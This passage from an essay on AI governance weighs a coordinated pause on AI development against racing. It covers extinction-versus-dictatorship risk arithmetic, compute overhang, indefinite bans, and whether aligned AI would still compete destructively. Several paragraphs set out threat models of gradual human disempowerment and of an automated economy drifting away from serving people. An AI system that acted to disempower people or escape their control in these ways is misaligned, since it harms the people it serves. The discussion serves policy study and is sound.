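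We can use invented numbers to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of permanent dictatorship. Suppose a free future is worth 1, a future dominated by an authoritarian state 0.5, and extinction 0. Suppose also that without restraint there is a 20% chance of extinction and, if humanity survives, a 10% chance that the authoritarian state dominates. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. If restraint halves the risk of extinction to 10%, it is worthwhile as long as the chance of authoritarian domination, if humanity survives, stays below about 31%. For someone who values the authoritarian future at only 0.1, the limit is about 21%. So someone can take permanent dictatorship very seriously and still accept a limited increase in its risk to make extinction less likely.

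Amodei's argument that a halt would hand AI to an authoritarian state is strongest against a halt by democracies alone. If China stopped too and inspectors could confirm it, that would not happen, though China might use the time to narrow the gap in chips or talent. So his claim that a halt is undesirable depends partly on his claim that it is infeasible. His plan to slow down only as much as the democracies' lead allows addresses both concerns, but if alignment takes longer than the lead lasts, developers will have to choose between launching an unsafe system and letting a rival catch up.

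### When the limits lift

Chips and algorithms can keep improving while training is limited, and AI researchers call the buildup of unused improvements an overhang. Suppose a two-year pause freezes the size of training runs, but algorithms become three times as efficient each year and companies double their stock of chips each year. When the pause ends, companies can train with 3² × 2² = 36 times as much effective computing power as before. Bostrom warns that AI might then advance explosively, without giving the world a chance to adapt to intermediate systems.

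Governments could avoid a sudden jump by lifting the limits gradually. Letting effective computing rise by about 35% a month would spread the 36-fold increase over a year, and governments could stop if tests found a problem. felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, also argues for moving slowly through the range of capabilities where safety work helps most. Carlsmith prefers checks at each new level of capability to a single pause after which the race resumes. A treaty could reduce the overhang by limiting chip production and research on algorithms, but this would require more of the intrusive enforcement that worries Carlsmith.

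The limits might also become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that a pause has a considerable chance of becoming a lasting ban without anyone formally deciding on one, citing restrictions on human genome editing as an example. Bostrom suggests this could happen because whoever is in charge at any given time may be neither very old nor very ill, and so always prefer to wait a little longer. Competition would normally prevent this, but a worldwide agreement would remove that competition. A permanent ban would be a success for people who never want superintelligence, but those who eventually want an aligned one should ask for a procedure that can approve it.

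### Whether aligned AI would make coordination unnecessary

Coordination is supposed to give people time to solve alignment, but it might still be needed even if a developer solved alignment soon. An aligned system pursues what its developers or humanity intend, and those may differ. If a company intends to defeat its competitors, an AI aligned with the company will help it do so. Two hostile governments with perfectly obedient AI can still have an arms race, and each AI may truthfully advise its government that slowing down alone would be dangerous.

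Competition could also wear away what people value without any war. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and their aligned AI systems earn 20% a year for each. The first group reinvests everything. The second spends a quarter of its income on art, leisure and caring for others, so its wealth grows at 15%. After 30 years, the second group owns 22% of the total, and after 100 years only 1.4%. The second group may not mind, since after 30 years it is 66 times as rich as when it started. But if wealth also buys land, weapons and political influence, it will have little say in how the world develops.

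The researcher Andrew Critch described a bleaker version in 2021, in which companies automate their management and trade increasingly with each other. Each company's systems do their jobs well, but the economy as a whole drifts away from serving people until it uses up resources they need to live. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a related argument that governments have looked after their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, and may do so less when AI can take over these roles.

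Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks that competition among well-aligned systems would resemble the coordination problems people already have with each other. Aligned systems would warn their owners about where competition was leading and help them find a way to avoid it. Shareholders who didn't want to suffocate could tell their companies to stop using up the air, and governments could tax or forbid what harmed everyone. On this view, an economy that destroyed its owners against their wishes would be evidence that its AI hadn't been aligned with them.

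Christiano had also suggested in 2019 that people with aligned AI could usually copy whatever strategy made their competitors successful. In the example above, the second group could reinvest everything for now and spend its wealth later on what it values. It would keep its half of the total but would have to postpone the life it wanted, perhaps for generations. He listed ways this could fail. For instance, people have to protect their fragile bodies, and a competitor that didn't care about human life wouldn't have to.

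Christiano's comparison is only partly encouraging, because people often fail to solve coordination problems even when they understand them. Aligned AI would give them better forecasts, easier negotiations, and perhaps ways to check promises without revealing secrets, but it would also help those who wanted to cheat. The outcome would depend on whether the people who were falling behind still had enough power to get new rules adopted. Coordination problems would still be preferable to losing control of AI, because people could notice and correct their mistakes.

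Aligned superintelligence would also arrive too late to help people agree on the restraint needed to build it safely. Weaker AI could help before then. Carlsmith suggests it could make chips easier to monitor and might let inspectors evaluate a rival's model without learning how it works. Both sides would first have to trust the AI doing the checking.
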